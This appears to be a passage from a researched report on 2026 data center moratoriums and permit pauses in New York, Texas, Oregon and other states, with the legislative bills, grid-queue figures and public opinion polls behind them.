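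Utilities would have to put these data centers in a separate rate class that pays the full cost of serving them. The bill goes further than most special rates in other states by also requiring regulators to charge large data centers for any increase they cause in the market price of power. That would close the main gap in rules that cover only lines and substations. But regulators would have to estimate what the price would have been without data centers, and developers would probably dispute the estimate. Utilities would have until June 2030 to put the new rates fully into effect.

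Other rules start at lower thresholds. From 2030, data centers of 5 MW or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources, rising to two-thirds in 2035 and 90% in 2040. Their builders would have to pay prevailing wages (the local standard rates for construction work) and use American iron and steel. Energy-efficiency goals would apply to data centers of 1 MW or more, and existing ones would have two years to meet them.

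New data centers of 20 MW or more, and existing ones that add at least 20 MW, would have to fund improvements in the host community. The money could pay for residents' heat pumps and solar panels, broadband, drinking water systems or noise reduction. Developers would also have to pay to prevent water shortages and pollution.

Assemblymember Anna Kelles explains in a newsletter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that the bill's one-year pause would not affect existing data centers. The efficiency goals and renewable energy rules would still apply to them.

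### How much development is at stake

In May 2026, 51 large projects were waiting to connect to New York's grid, according to Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk*. Their combined demand was 12,670 MW, more than twice what New York City uses. The figure comes from NYISO, the state's grid operator, and is a reliable total of the power requested.

It is a much weaker guide to how many data centers the order has stopped. Only one of the 51 projects was under construction, and some are factories. The New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* counts 28 data centers with a demand of 9,682 MW, about three-quarters of the total. Some of those may be too small for the order to cover, may have complete applications, or may never have been likely to go ahead.

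NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026), by the grid's independent market monitor, notes that large users, mainly cryptocurrency miners, totaling only about 500 MW had started operating in the past decade. Users totaling more than 8,000 MW applied in 2025 alone. The monitor says NYISO has no way to predict how many of the projects companies will build.

In July 2025, when the queue held 6,055 MW, NYISO expected 2,500 to 4,000 MW of it (41% to 66%) to be on the grid by 2035. The share could be lower for requests that have arrived since, if more of them are speculative.

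The $10 billion figure is much weaker, and it isn't a usable estimate of what the order halted. It appeared in the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), published the day Hochul signed the order. In June, Bisnow had given the same amount as the value of all data center projects due by 2030, without explaining how it got the number. A single 500 MW project in Genesee County would cost $19.4 billion, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). At that price per megawatt, $10 billion would pay for about 260 MW, less than the Lysander proposal alone. Bisnow's figure may be lower because it leaves out computers or counts only some projects.

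A Hochul staffer, asked about the Genesee County project, told Axios that the order would probably affect any project that still needed discretionary DEC permits. Another large proposal would turn a former coal plant on Cayuga Lake into a 138 MW campus that could grow to 400 MW.

These projects are large for such a small market. New York and New Jersey together had 657 MW of data centers in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia. The order therefore affects New York's plans more than the country's current computing capacity.

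### Objections and Hochul's reply

Business groups warned that developers would build elsewhere. Stacey Sikes, acting head of the Long Island Association, said the AI race "will not pause for New York" (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). Mark McManus, president of the national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, accused Hochul of "taking her ball and going home" instead of writing safeguards.

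Hochul replied that regulators needed time to prepare for the facilities' water and energy needs. "We have no choice but to address these challenges," she said, adding that progress should not bring higher bills, depleted water supplies or noise. This is a reasonable case for writing rules first, but it doesn't address the warning about lost investment. A developer may wait if its site has an old power plant's grid connection, as in Montgomery County, but others will probably leave.

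Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, wanted to judge projects individually and let communities accept data centers if they chose. Under the order, a town that wants a large data center can approve it but still has to wait for DEC. Kate Boicourt, the Environmental Defense Fund's New York director, argued that separate local rules could shift development from one municipality to another.

In June, a vice president of the Business Council of New York State called the bill's requirements "expansive and unworkable", according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. The president of the state's pipe trades association objected only to the year-long freeze. NetChoice, a technology trade group, complained that the bill singles out data centers for reviews that similar industrial facilities don't face. The complaint is valid for electricity,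 since NYISO lists chip factories among the users driving up demand and both measures exempt manufacturing.

Environmental groups mostly welcomed the order but wanted it to go further. Laura Shindell of Food & Water Watch said it left out smaller data centers that communities had also opposed. Her organization had proposed a three-year pause.

### The bill's status in December

Pressure on Hochul to sign the bill continued after the order. Rockland County officials joined the campaign in August, according to News 12 Westchester's *Calls grow in Rockland for Gov. Hochul to sign Responsible Data Center* (2026). About 200 people gathered in Lansing to support the bill, according to *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026). On September 21, Hochul announced transparency, safety and incident reporting requirements for data center developers and operators. These requirements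 do not extend the permit halt to smaller sites, though Hallum (2026) calls them restrictions in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*.

On December 2, the bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at a rally that day. New York's legislature often waits months before formally sending a bill to the governor, which gives both sides time to negotiate. Hochul could sign the bill, veto it, or sign it after legislative leaders agree to amend it in 2027.

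The bill's one-year pause starts when it becomes law, so the delay has pushed back the date the pause would end. If Hochul signed it unchanged at the end of December, DEC could not approve most new data centers of 20 MW or more until the end of 2027, about five months after the order's expected end. Larger projects would have to wait for both pauses to end. The bill's environmental study would be due in mid-2028.

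## City pauses and the governor's halt in Texas

Denton adopted a 90-day pause on new data centers on December 1, 2026, almost four months after its council first voted to pursue one. Fort Worth's council voted in August to start the same process but still had no pause in early December. Governor Greg Abbott's statewide halts took effect much faster and covered far more projects. His office ended one of them ten days after he lost the November election.

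### What Texas cities and counties may do

Texas cities can use zoning to decide where data centers may go and to require case-by-case approval, but counties have very little zoning power. Outside city limits, where developers find the largest sites, a county can refuse a tax abatement or negotiate over roads, but it usually cannot reject a data center on land-use grounds. Disputes over data centers in Hill and Hood counties have already led to lawsuits.

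Some cities can stop a project without a moratorium. In Prosper, north of Dallas, the planning commission voted 7–0 to recommend denying a $580 million data center. The developer withdrew in September, hours before the town council was due to discuss it, according to The Dallas Focal's *Denton Joins Growing North Texas Pushback with 90-Day Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Other cities lack suitable rules. Five Dallas council members wanted to add a land-use category for data centers to the city code, according to Ruby's *Data center bans have been challenged, but Dallas wants more control* (2026).

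Lubbock's council passed a resolution in September to begin the process for a 90-day pause on large data centers. It then had to hold two public hearings before the pause could start, according to Larned (2026), in *Lubbock takes first step toward data center moratorium*. A Texas city can extend a pause by another 90 days if it holds a further hearing and explains why it needs more time, so a pause can last about six months, compared with two years in California. After an extension, state law bars another moratorium on data centers for two years.

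The slow process also gives developers time to apply for permits before a pause takes effect. Under Texas law, a project generally remains subject to the rules in force when the developer filed its first permit application.

### Fort Worth's vote to begin

Five Fort Worth council members called for a moratorium in a July 9 letter that raised questions about data centers' effects on the environment, the grid and neighborhood noise, according to The Real Deal's *Fort Worth City Council members call for data center development moratorium* (2026). On August 11, the full council voted unanimously to start the process. The 90-day halt would begin in February 2027 if the council approved it, according to Lopez's *Data center moratorium takes first steps* (2026).

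Some coverage mistook the August vote for the moratorium. The headline of KLIF's *Fort Worth City Council approves 90-day pause on new data center projects* (2026) is wrong, although the article correctly says the council was only considering one. The proposed moratorium would stop the city from accepting, processing or approving new applications. Since August, developers have had time to file before any moratorium begins.

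During the pause, a city commission led by Michael Slattery, an environmental scientist at Texas Christian University, reviewed about 1,500 resident surveys and made 19 recommendations. They include closed-loop cooling that does not evaporate water, zoning standards to protect homes, and noise limits that vary by neighborhood. The commission also wants a pilot study of low-frequency noise, which ordinary decibel limits largely miss.

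City leaders received the recommendations on November 10 (Castillo and Freemon, 2026, *Fort Worth leaders receive data center recommendations*). The council may not need the pause if it turns them into zoning rules before February. Otherwise, 90 days leaves little time to draft rules, hold hearings and vote.

### Denton's 90 days

Denton's council approved the city's second data center in January 2026, and residents' objections became an issue in local campaigns. In early August, the council voted 4–3 to proceed toward a possible moratorium (McPhate, 2026, *Denton moves toward data center moratorium*). The first of two hearings followed in late September. By then, the data center company Core Scientific was interested in more land (McPhate, 2026, *Denton holds first hearing on a data center moratorium*).

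Denton's final vote on December 1 was 6–0, after a process that took more than 90 days. Pearce (2026), in *Denton unanimously votes to pause new data center developments*, reported that the pause prevents any new data center development in the city for 90 days.

Denton cited a shortage of water, electricity and other resources, according to a KERA report quoted by Isom's Morning Coffee (2026) in *IMC NORTH TEXAS REPORT, 12-3-26*. The pause covers land within the city limits, the areas where Denton has the right to provide water and sewer service, and the territory of its city-owned electric utility. A developer therefore cannot avoid it just by moving across the city line and asking Denton for water or power. The pause may be harder to defend outside the city limits, because a utility with an exclusive service area normally has a duty to serve customers there.

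The pause does not undo the two approvals an earlier council granted. One was for Core Scientific's hyperscale AI data center, which faces state enforcement over alleged air pollution violations, including excessive emissions and failure to obtain the federal permit required of major polluters. New zoning rules may do little about that site, so residents depend on the state regulator.

Denton can renew the pause in March. A renewal would last until about the end of the regular legislative session, but new state laws generally would not take effect until September 1. The city would need its own rules in place by June to avoid a gap.

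### Abbott's June instruction on grid costs

Abbott had welcomed data centers, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." By summer 2026, rural communities were objecting to projects that they feared would strain the grid and local water supplies.

On June 10, 2026, Governor Abbott wrote to the Public Utility Commission (PUC), which regulates utilities, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid in most of the state. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans* (2026), he told the PUC to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need. That alone would not shield households from higher wholesale power prices. He also told the PUC to begin reducing households' transmission costs by July 31, and promised to seek laws on water-efficient cooling,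 noise, distance from neighbors and tax incentives.

The letter did not stop any projects, and the agencies doubted they had enough authority. The PUC's chair, Thomas Gleeson, replied on July 17 with a list of steps already taken and a request that the legislature grant more authority. Weber (2026) reported on the same request in *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*. The agencies already had Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that, according to the law firm Troutman, requires users of 75 MW or more to disclose information and accept power cuts under some conditions.

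### The August 3 halt and the audit

On August 3, Abbott ordered the PUC and ERCOT to audit data centers seeking grid connections before letting any more advance. He said some data centers had failed to comply with a PUC survey of water and power use, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each project must disclose:

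- tax breaks, grants and other public money it receives or expects
- annual and peak electricity use, and any power plants it is building or buying power from
- annual and peak water use, the source of the water and the type of cooling
- measures to protect neighbors, such as noise control, setbacks and traffic improvements
- who owns and controls the project

Data on peak water use may be the most useful to a town, but residents will benefit only if the agencies publish figures for individual sites.

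ERCOT runs most of the audit and reports to the PUC. The Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, conducts a separate audit. According to the law firm Pillsbury, ERCOT's part checks whether projects of 75 MW or more qualify for Batch Zero, its new group study of large users, and collects information on community effects from data centers of 25 MW or more that are not yet running.

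Batch Zero replaces separate studies with one study of how much power the transmission network can deliver to all the large users. ERCOT first sorts projects into those it has already studied enough, those that need study now and those that must wait for a later round. ERCOT was due to announce these classifications on August 7, but on the day of Abbott's order, its *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) said it would not do so.

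Developers had already signed statements that their projects met the requirements. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) explains that ERCOT would use the audit to check those statements. A project would lose its place in Batch Zero if its developer gave materially false information or failed to respond.

ERCOT had already planned to verify projects after classifying them. Abbott's order made the check happen earlier and added the questions about taxes, water and neighbors. The delay may be modest. On August 20, the PUC approved ERCOT's request for more time, and ERCOT expected to issue conditional classifications while the audit continued. In its August filing, ERCOT did not ask to move the April 9, 2027, deadline for the study's results.

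### Why the queue is so large

When Abbott announced the audit, ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 connection requests totaling 474 GW, more than five times the record demand on its grid. About 90% of the requested power was for data centers. At full load, 474 GW would supply about 384 million average homes, nearly three times as many as the country has.

Companies will not build most of what is in the queue. Officials acknowledged that much of it may be speculative or duplicated (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). A developer that wants one 300 MW data center may apply at three sites, which adds 900 MW to the queue, and build at whichever gets power first. Others apply before they have a customer or financing, because a grid connection makes land more valuable. Even serious projects can fail for lack of turbines, transformers or tenants.

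New York's grid operator once expected at least 41% of the large electricity users in its queue to be running by 2035. At that rate, Texas would add 194 GW of demand, more than twice its record peak, which is hard to believe. But even if companies built only a tenth of the Texas queue, demand would grow by 47 GW, more than half the record.

The audit covers a smaller and probably more serious group of projects. ERCOT officials first estimated that it would include 250 to 300 projects with about 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). The number later grew to 465, probably because ERCOT added projects between 25 and 75 MW. These 465 projects are about a quarter of the requests in the August queue, so early descriptions of an audit of nearly 2,000 data centers overstated its scope.

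### The September 21 order on environmental permits

On September 21, Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits to data centers until they completed the ERCOT and water board audits. Abbott said TCEQ would need to consider the audit information when it ruled on future applications, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026).

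The order covered air permits and the stormwater permits that large construction sites need. In October, the advocacy groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance found that TCEQ's automated filing system had continued to clear some construction permits despite the order, according to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026). The agency suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and required paper applications.

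### Connections, permits and on-site power

Blocking a grid connection does not stop a company from building. Gibson Dunn wrote that the August order was "not a moratorium on data center development," and the energy law firm Beatty Wozniak likewise says it was not a statutory ban on construction. A developer with its permits could keep building and hope for a connection by the time it finished, though lenders might be less willing to wait.

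A project that generates all its own power needs no grid connection, but it needs an air permit if it burns gas and usually a stormwater permit before it clears the land. The September order therefore closed a route that the August order had left open.

| Project | August halt on connections | September halt on permits |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the grid and state permits | Blocked | Blocked |
| Needs the grid but already has its permits | Can build, but must wait for power | No effect |
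| Makes all its own power but needs permits | No effect | Blocked |
| Makes all its own power and has its permits | No effect | No effect |

The August halt also did not apply outside ERCOT's grid, in places such as El Paso. Projects that combined a grid connection with their own generation still had to wait, but Pillsbury considered them better aligned with Abbott's policy than projects that relied entirely on the grid.

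Since TCEQ resumed issuing permits, companies with on-site generation have had an advantage. One of its first approvals was an air permit for a gas plant that would serve SpaceX's proposed $24 billion data center at Starbase, in the Rio Grande Valley. The plant would have 35 turbines producing about 750 MW. On-site plants reduce demand on the grid, but neighbors may get more air pollution and noise, as residents of Southaven, Mississippi, have found.

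### Industry, Miller and the election

Companies did not openly fight the audit. Within weeks, some said they were willing to comply, according to Holland & Knight lawyers Warner and Thornton (2026). Developers with land, money and customers may benefit if the audit removes speculative rivals from the queue. But delays can be expensive for them too, and Troutman advised companies whose contracts depended on connection dates to check their termination clauses.

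Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller, a Republican like Abbott, wanted a law. A law would have been more durable than the permit halt, which Abbott's office could end with a notice.

Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called a temporary moratorium "a scam" and predicted that he would lift it on November 4, the day after the election. Abbott's office told TCEQ on November 13 that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community effects, and the agency was issuing permits again by November 16.

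The timing supports her suspicion about the permit halt, which began six weeks before the election and ended soon after it. Abbott had said the halt would last until data centers completed both audits, but ERCOT had not published its findings when the halt ended. Kathryn Guerra of Public Citizen complained that TCEQ was issuing permits without sharing ERCOT's results, and her group called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign.

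The grid audit is harder to dismiss as a campaign move. ERCOT had planned part of it before Abbott's order, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026), and a queue five times the record peak demand would need checking in any year.

### Where the halts stand in December

TCEQ has resumed its normal review of data center permits, ending the September halt after about eight weeks. Only the permit halt ended in November, and Abbott's office ended it deliberately, although The Dallas Focal's *Denton Council Unanimously Backs 90-Day Pause on New Data Centers* (2026) says that his statewide pause "expired" that month.

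The August halt on grid approvals appears to still be in force, because the audit it depends on is unfinished. By November 5, ERCOT had responses from 433 of the 465 projects, or 93%. Because so few responses are missing, the audit will remove many projects only if ERCOT finds false statements in the responses it has. ERCOT aims to publish its findings on December 10, and the PUC plans to discuss them on December 17.

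Any decision then may not last long, because Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and has promised an immediate moratorium on new data center approvals until the legislature passes protections. Before the election, she told a television station that it would apply to "any new permits." Bickerton (2026), in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans*, reported that she also wants laws requiring union labor and banning nondisclosure agreements.

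Hinojosa can replace Abbott's directives on her first day and choose who chairs the PUC and TCEQ, but she needs the legislature to make the rules permanent. Developers therefore have about two months between the end of Abbott's permit halt and the possible start of hers. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen expected the burst of permits to make Democrats firmer in their demands and an early deal between Hinojosa and developers less likely.

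## Oregon and the other state governments

In October 2026, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing air and water permits for new or expanding data centers until July 2027. Like the governors of New York and Texas, she acted without a new law. Legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August, according to McGuireWoods. Only the legislatures of Maine and New York passed one, and neither bill had become law by early December.

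### Hillsboro's 120 days

Hillsboro, a technology hub west of Portland, adopted a moratorium on July 27 that appears to be the first in Oregon to stop applications. Hood River's council passed a resolution in April and renewed it in November, but Walker describes it as "largely symbolic" in *Data center pause renewed by Hood River City Council*.

Hillsboro already had 16 data center sites, and five more were under construction or seeking permits, according to *Hillsboro Pauses New Data Centers for 120 Days* (Megaw, 2026). During the moratorium, the city is not accepting applications for new or expanded data centers, or for large battery storage, as the main use of a site. Projects with earlier applications can continue, so the moratorium probably does not affect most of those five.

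A company can still add a data center to a factory or office campus if it stays within limits such as 20% of the floor area and 20 MW of electrical capacity. The capacity limit is generous, since Maine's and New York's bills would have applied starting at 20 MW.

In October, Hillsboro's council unanimously approved zoning rules on where data centers can go, and staff began drafting building and environmental standards. The council was due to vote November 17 on extending the moratorium to as late as May 2027, according to The Portland Focal's *Hillsboro Weighs Extending Data Center Moratorium as City Drafts Environmental Rules* (2026).

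### What Oregon law requires of a city

An Oregon statute sets demanding requirements for local moratoriums. A city must notify the state's land-use department at least 45 days before its final hearing and justify the moratorium in written findings. One possible justification is that development would otherwise cause a shortage of water, sewer capacity or other public facilities.

Without such a shortage, the city has to show a "compelling need." It must find that its existing rules cannot prevent irrevocable harm, that the alternatives are unsatisfactory, and that it has the resources to write new rules in time. This kind of moratorium can initially last up to 120 days. The city can extend it by up to six months after another hearing if the problem remains and the city is making reasonable progress.

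The notice period gives developers time to file, and Oregon generally judges an application by the rules in force when the developer submits it. In July, Kotek canceled plans for a data center in Salem, according to *Oregon governor sets broad-based pause on data centers* (Webster, 2026). The site belonged to the state's prison system. The developers then submitted plans for private land just before Salem's council met to consider a moratorium, according to *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (The Corvallis Advocate, 2026).

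### Kotek's support for local pauses

On August 7, Kotek said she supported local moratoriums and a pause "until we can get this right." *Oregon Governor Backs Local Data Center Pauses* (Megaw, 2026) reports that she also said current law did not allow a statewide ban, and that she referred that question to her Data Center Advisory Committee.

Local officials could infer from her statement that the state was unlikely to oppose them, which matters when a city has to notify a state agency and defend its findings. The statement gave cities no new legal power, and Hillsboro had acted 11 days earlier. Her Republican opponent, State Senator Christine Drazan, took a similar position, so a council could adopt a pause without siding with one candidate.

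On September 1, Washington County, which includes Hillsboro, decided against a moratorium despite Kotek's support (Megaw, *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*, 2026). Woodburn adopted one later that month because officials doubted that the city could supply enough water (OPB, *Woodburn council passes moratorium on new data centers*, 2026).

### From state land to pollution permits

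Kotek had set up the seven-member advisory committee in January, and its cost-benefit analysis was due by mid-September. She changed the assignment shortly before the deadline. The committee instead published 20 pages of preliminary findings and questions, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). She therefore had no recommendation on a statewide pause before the November election.

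On September 8, at a rally for a three-year statewide moratorium, Kotek announced a narrower order. It required state agencies to stop work until July 1, 2027, on unapproved requests to buy, lease or cross state property for data centers, according to Porter's *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027* (2026). The order probably stopped very little. The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026) reports that Kotek's office later said no state agency was considering a data center on state property. The order could still affect a project on private land that needs a power line across state land.

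The October measure was much stronger. In an October 9 letter, Kotek told the Department of Environmental Quality (DEQ) to pause all air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers. She also told it to stop processing requests from cities and counties to renew or change their wastewater permits to accommodate data centers, according to OPB's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026). A developer therefore cannot avoid the pause by sending its wastewater through a city system whose permit would need to be renewed or changed.

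DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls the pause a "de facto data center moratorium." As in New York, most large data centers need the permits the state is withholding. Unlike New York's order, Kotek's letter has no size threshold, but a small data center may not need a DEQ permit.

Kotek maintained that she could not order a statewide moratorium without the legislature, and her office said the permit pause was within DEQ's administrative authority. She did not announce the pause. Oregon Rural Action, a nonprofit that wants a three-year moratorium, circulated the letter on October 13, the day of the last debate in the governor's race.

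### Eastern Oregon's objections

The pause could hold up Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center in Boardman, because DEQ was still reviewing its air permit. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, said the pause would eliminate thousands of construction jobs and halt billions of dollars of investment. If Amazon waits until July, most of those jobs would be delayed rather than lost.

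On October 20, the city council in Umatilla, where Amazon has a data center complex, declared an emergency "due to the threat of widespread financial loss." Council members hoped to persuade Kotek to reverse the pause and did not rule out legal action, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). One resident, Mary Cahill, asked whether the town had become too dependent on the industry's money.

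Umatilla's complaint has some merit. Eastern Oregon has nearly twice as many data centers as western Oregon, including most of the hyperscale ones. A local moratorium would have let Hillsboro pause while Umatilla kept building, but the permit pause applies to both. However, air pollution and demand for power extend beyond Umatilla, so the town's consent does not determine whether its neighbors should accept them.

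### Oregon's next decision

The advisory committee finished its recommendations around the start of December. It proposed halving data centers' tax breaks and ending secrecy about their use of resources, according to *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* (McNamara, 2026). The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026) reports that the committee also recommended a clean energy requirement, detailed water reporting and a new state office to oversee the industry.

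Data centers will receive at least $450 million in Oregon property tax breaks this year, a figure the head of the Legislative Revenue Office called "pretty close." Halving the breaks would raise about $225 million a year if the change applied to existing agreements and companies still built as much. In June, a new law restricted one kind of tax incentive for data centers.

The legislature convenes in January 2027. Its odd-year sessions can last 160 days, so this one should finish shortly before the permit pause ends. Legislators can also consider a three-year moratorium on large data centers that Democrats proposed in August.

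### Maine's veto

On April 14, Maine's legislature became the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium. The bill, LD 307, would have paused data centers above 20 MW until November 2027 while a council studied their effects on the grid and ratepayers.

Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill ten days later. She supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at the former Androscoggin Mill in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). The mill closed in 2023, and she expected the data center to bring jobs back to the town. She still planned to create a similar council, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026).

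She objected to the bill's effect on one project, so her veto is weak evidence that governors find statewide pauses unacceptable. The bill's supporters would have given up little by exempting that project.

### Pennsylvania's conditions

Pennsylvania's governor issued an order in August that sets conditions on data centers rather than halting them. Developers of data centers above 25 MW must pay for the power plants and lines that serve them, meet binding environmental standards, and get the local government's consent before the state issues permits. McGuireWoods reports that the governor called these conditions the "strictest guardrails in the nation."

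Local consent may be the most important condition. State courts generally expect each municipality to allow every lawful use somewhere, so a township can't easily keep data centers out on its own. The order's effect will depend on how many developers choose the slower permit route instead of accepting its terms.

Conditions let a developer proceed if it can pay for them and win the town's approval. A halt stops both good and bad projects, but it gives the state time to find out which conditions it needs. A bill in Pennsylvania's House would combine the two approaches by pausing "high impact" data centers for three years and letting municipalities prohibit them.

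### Virginia's proposal

In October, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year statewide moratorium, DCD reported. Virginia is the largest data center market, and only the state can impose a general pause there because local governments lack the power.

The proposal is unlikely to pass. An earlier bill, HB 1515, failed in 2026. It would have stopped local governments from approving rezonings or site plans for new data centers until July 2028, or until utilities had connected all the projects already waiting. A three-year halt would also slow the growth in tax revenue that counties such as Loudoun rely on.

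### Bills in 15 states

The table lists moratorium proposals outside New York and Texas. "Introduced" means a bill was pending when the Rockefeller Institute checked on June 8 or, for Kansas, when Stateside compiled its list in the spring. Regular sessions in Maryland, Minnesota, Oklahoma and South Carolina had ended by June 8, so the bills marked "Introduced" in those states had failed.

| State | Bill | Threshold | Proposed length | Fate |
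|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | HB 1059 | None | To December 2028 | Failed |
| Kansas | SB 531 | Counties short of water | Not reported | Introduced |
| Maine | LD 307 | 20 MW | To November 2027 | Vetoed |
| Maryland | HB 120 | None | Not reported | Died at end of session |
| Michigan | HB 5594, HB 5595 | None | To April 2027 | Introduced |
| Minnesota | HB 4888, SB 4298 | 100 MW | Until a state study, at least to July 2027 | Died at end of session |
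| New Hampshire | HB 1265 | None | 1 year | Introduced |
| Oklahoma | SB 1488 | 100 MW | To November 2029 | Died at end of session |
| Oregon | Responsible Data Center Development Act | "Large" | 3 years | Proposed for 2027 |
| Pennsylvania | HB 2533 | 25 MW | 3 years | Introduced |
| South Carolina | H 5526 | 5 MW | Until the state adopts oversight rules | Died at end of session |
| South Dakota | SB 232 | 50 MW | To June 30, 2027 | Failed |
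| Vermont | S 205 | 100 MW, AI only | To 2030 | Introduced |
| Virginia | HB 1515 | 1 MW | To July 2028 or until connections are complete | Failed |
| Wisconsin | SB 1061, AB 1099 | 100 MW | Until data centers meet set conditions | Failed |

Virginia's bill would have covered nearly every commercial data center and Wisconsin's only the largest, but neither advanced, so the thresholds do not explain which bills failed. Wisconsin's was also unusual because, as the Rockefeller Institute reads it, it would have prohibited existing data centers from operating until they met the conditions.

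Missouri's HB 3390 would permanently limit where hyperscale data centers can be built. It would bar them from agricultural, residential and conservation land and from anywhere within five miles of state waters. If "state waters" includes ordinary streams, the bill would rule out most of Missouri.

### Why state bills failed while local pauses spread

Part of the contrast comes from the number of governments involved. Two of the 50 state legislatures (4%) passed a moratorium, close to the share of local governments that had adopted one in GatherGov's records. But local proposals that reached a decision were much more likely to take effect, since GatherGov found few outright rejections.

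The state bills were at a disadvantage because most legislatures meet in the first half of the year, and many had adjourned before local measures surged in July. Governors issued the only statewide halts that took effect, all between July and October. The 2027 sessions will be a fairer test of support for the bills.

A state bill has to get through committees, both chambers (Nebraska has only one) and the governor, and opponents can stop it at any step, whereas a county board can often adopt a pause with one hearing and a simple majority.

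The most important difference between a local and a statewide pause is probably who loses out. When Hillsboro pauses data centers, Umatilla loses nothing and may even gain a project. A statewide pause also stops the places that want data centers, and they have legislators and can appeal to the governor. In Maine, one project in a place that wanted it was enough to defeat the bill. Building unions also have more reason to fight a statewide pause.

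Unlike towns, state legislators can also change utility rates and repeal state tax breaks, which lets them respond to angry voters without stopping construction. In 2025, states enacted more than 40 of over 200 bills on data centers' siting, energy use, taxes and environmental standards, according to McGuireWoods. A rural county with no rules for data centers has fewer choices, and a pause is often the quickest one.

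## Polls, parties and ballot measures

Most Americans oppose having a data center built near them, and several 2026 polls found majorities against it in both parties. Democrats oppose it more strongly, and Republicans are more willing to see data centers built elsewhere in the country. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, 40 of them against the industry.

### How far opposition crosses party lines

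When Gallup first asked about data centers, in March 2026, 71% of adults opposed one in their area and 27% favored it, according to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Nearly half were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to data centers differed little between cities and rural areas, but it was highest in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%), the regions with the most local pauses.

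The table also includes surveys from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*. ITIF, a technology think tank that wants more data centers, published another, *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the NBC News exit poll.

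| Poll | Dates (2026) | Respondents | Proposal | Opposed | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, in Jones | March 2–18 | US adults | AI data center in their area | 71% | Strongly opposed: 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents, 39% of Republicans |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens | New data centers in their area | 61% | 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans, 53% of independents |
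| ITIF | August 8–12 | 2,007 adults | New data center in their community | 46% | Not given |
| POLITICO | October | Americans | Data centers within three miles of home | 50% | Not given |
| NBC News, in Stanciuc | November 3 | Voters | New data center in their community | 76% | Not given |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published November 23 | Voters | Local data center | 57% | Not given |
| University of Virginia | Undated | 3,200 Americans | AI data center in their local area | 66% | Majorities in both parties |

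Polls differ on whether most Republicans oppose data centers. Gallup, Annenberg and the University of Virginia each found that most did. But the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that in POLITICO's July poll, only 33% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles, compared with 53% of Kamala Harris's voters.

Democrats and Republicans differ less on how data centers affect home energy costs than on how they affect the environment. In a January survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans said data centers were mostly bad for the environment. 44% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans said they were mostly bad for home energy costs.

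Opposition grew quickly during the year. Half of Americans opposed data centers within three miles of home in October, up from 28% in January. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the share who thought data centers mostly hurt nearby quality of life rose from 30% in January to 49% in a survey of 10,548 adults that ended in August. Comparisons within one pollster's surveys are better evidence of a trend than comparisons between different pollsters. The parties also moved further apart, according to *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026), published in July.

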